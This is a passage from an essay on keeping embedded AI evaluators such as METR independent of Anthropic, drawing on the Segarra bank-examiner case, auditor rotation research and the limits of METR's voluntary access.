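The New York Fed said it fired Segarra for her performance and rejected her account of its supervision. She chose what to record, and outsiders can't settle whether she was right about the policy. But her colleagues didn't know she was recording them, so the tapes are better evidence of how they behaved than interviews would be. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 because the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was not a law or regulation. AI researchers who warn of dangers that break no law face the same gap in legal protection.

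Segarra had not been there long enough to be co-opted, and her own employer removed her. Rotation can't protect an examiner whose managers want good relations with the company more than they want her findings. METR has no record of removing examiners this way, but it does need companies to invite it back. Its leaders should decide now what would make them withdraw from Anthropic, and publish those conditions.

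### What AI companies can borrow

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank can't refuse them its records or ask them to leave, and their agencies can order it to change what it does. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can end the arrangement. But METR can publish its findings, whereas the law keeps most of what bank examiners find secret. Publication is almost the only power METR has, so cuts to what it publishes do much more damage than they would in banking. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would make METR's position much more like that of bank examiners.

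Term lengths from other professions are a poor guide to how long AI evaluators should serve. Five years suits auditors because accounting rules change slowly and thousands of people can do the job, but an AI company may replace its best model several times in one year. The directors in Huang and Hilary's study took most of a decade to reach their best performance, and no AI evaluator has been inside a company for a year. This evidence doesn't show whether an evaluator's judgement starts to slip after six months or six years.

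The mechanisms apply better to AI companies. Auditors in China became stricter when they knew a successor would see their work, and this should hold for anyone who cares about their reputation. The banking study suggests that two examiners with different employers are more useful than one examiner with a time limit, because differences between their ratings show which one is lenient. Anthropic says it would eventually like several evaluators with full access, each publishing its own analysis. If two of them took turns assessing the company every six months, using the same evidence, each would know the other would soon read its files.
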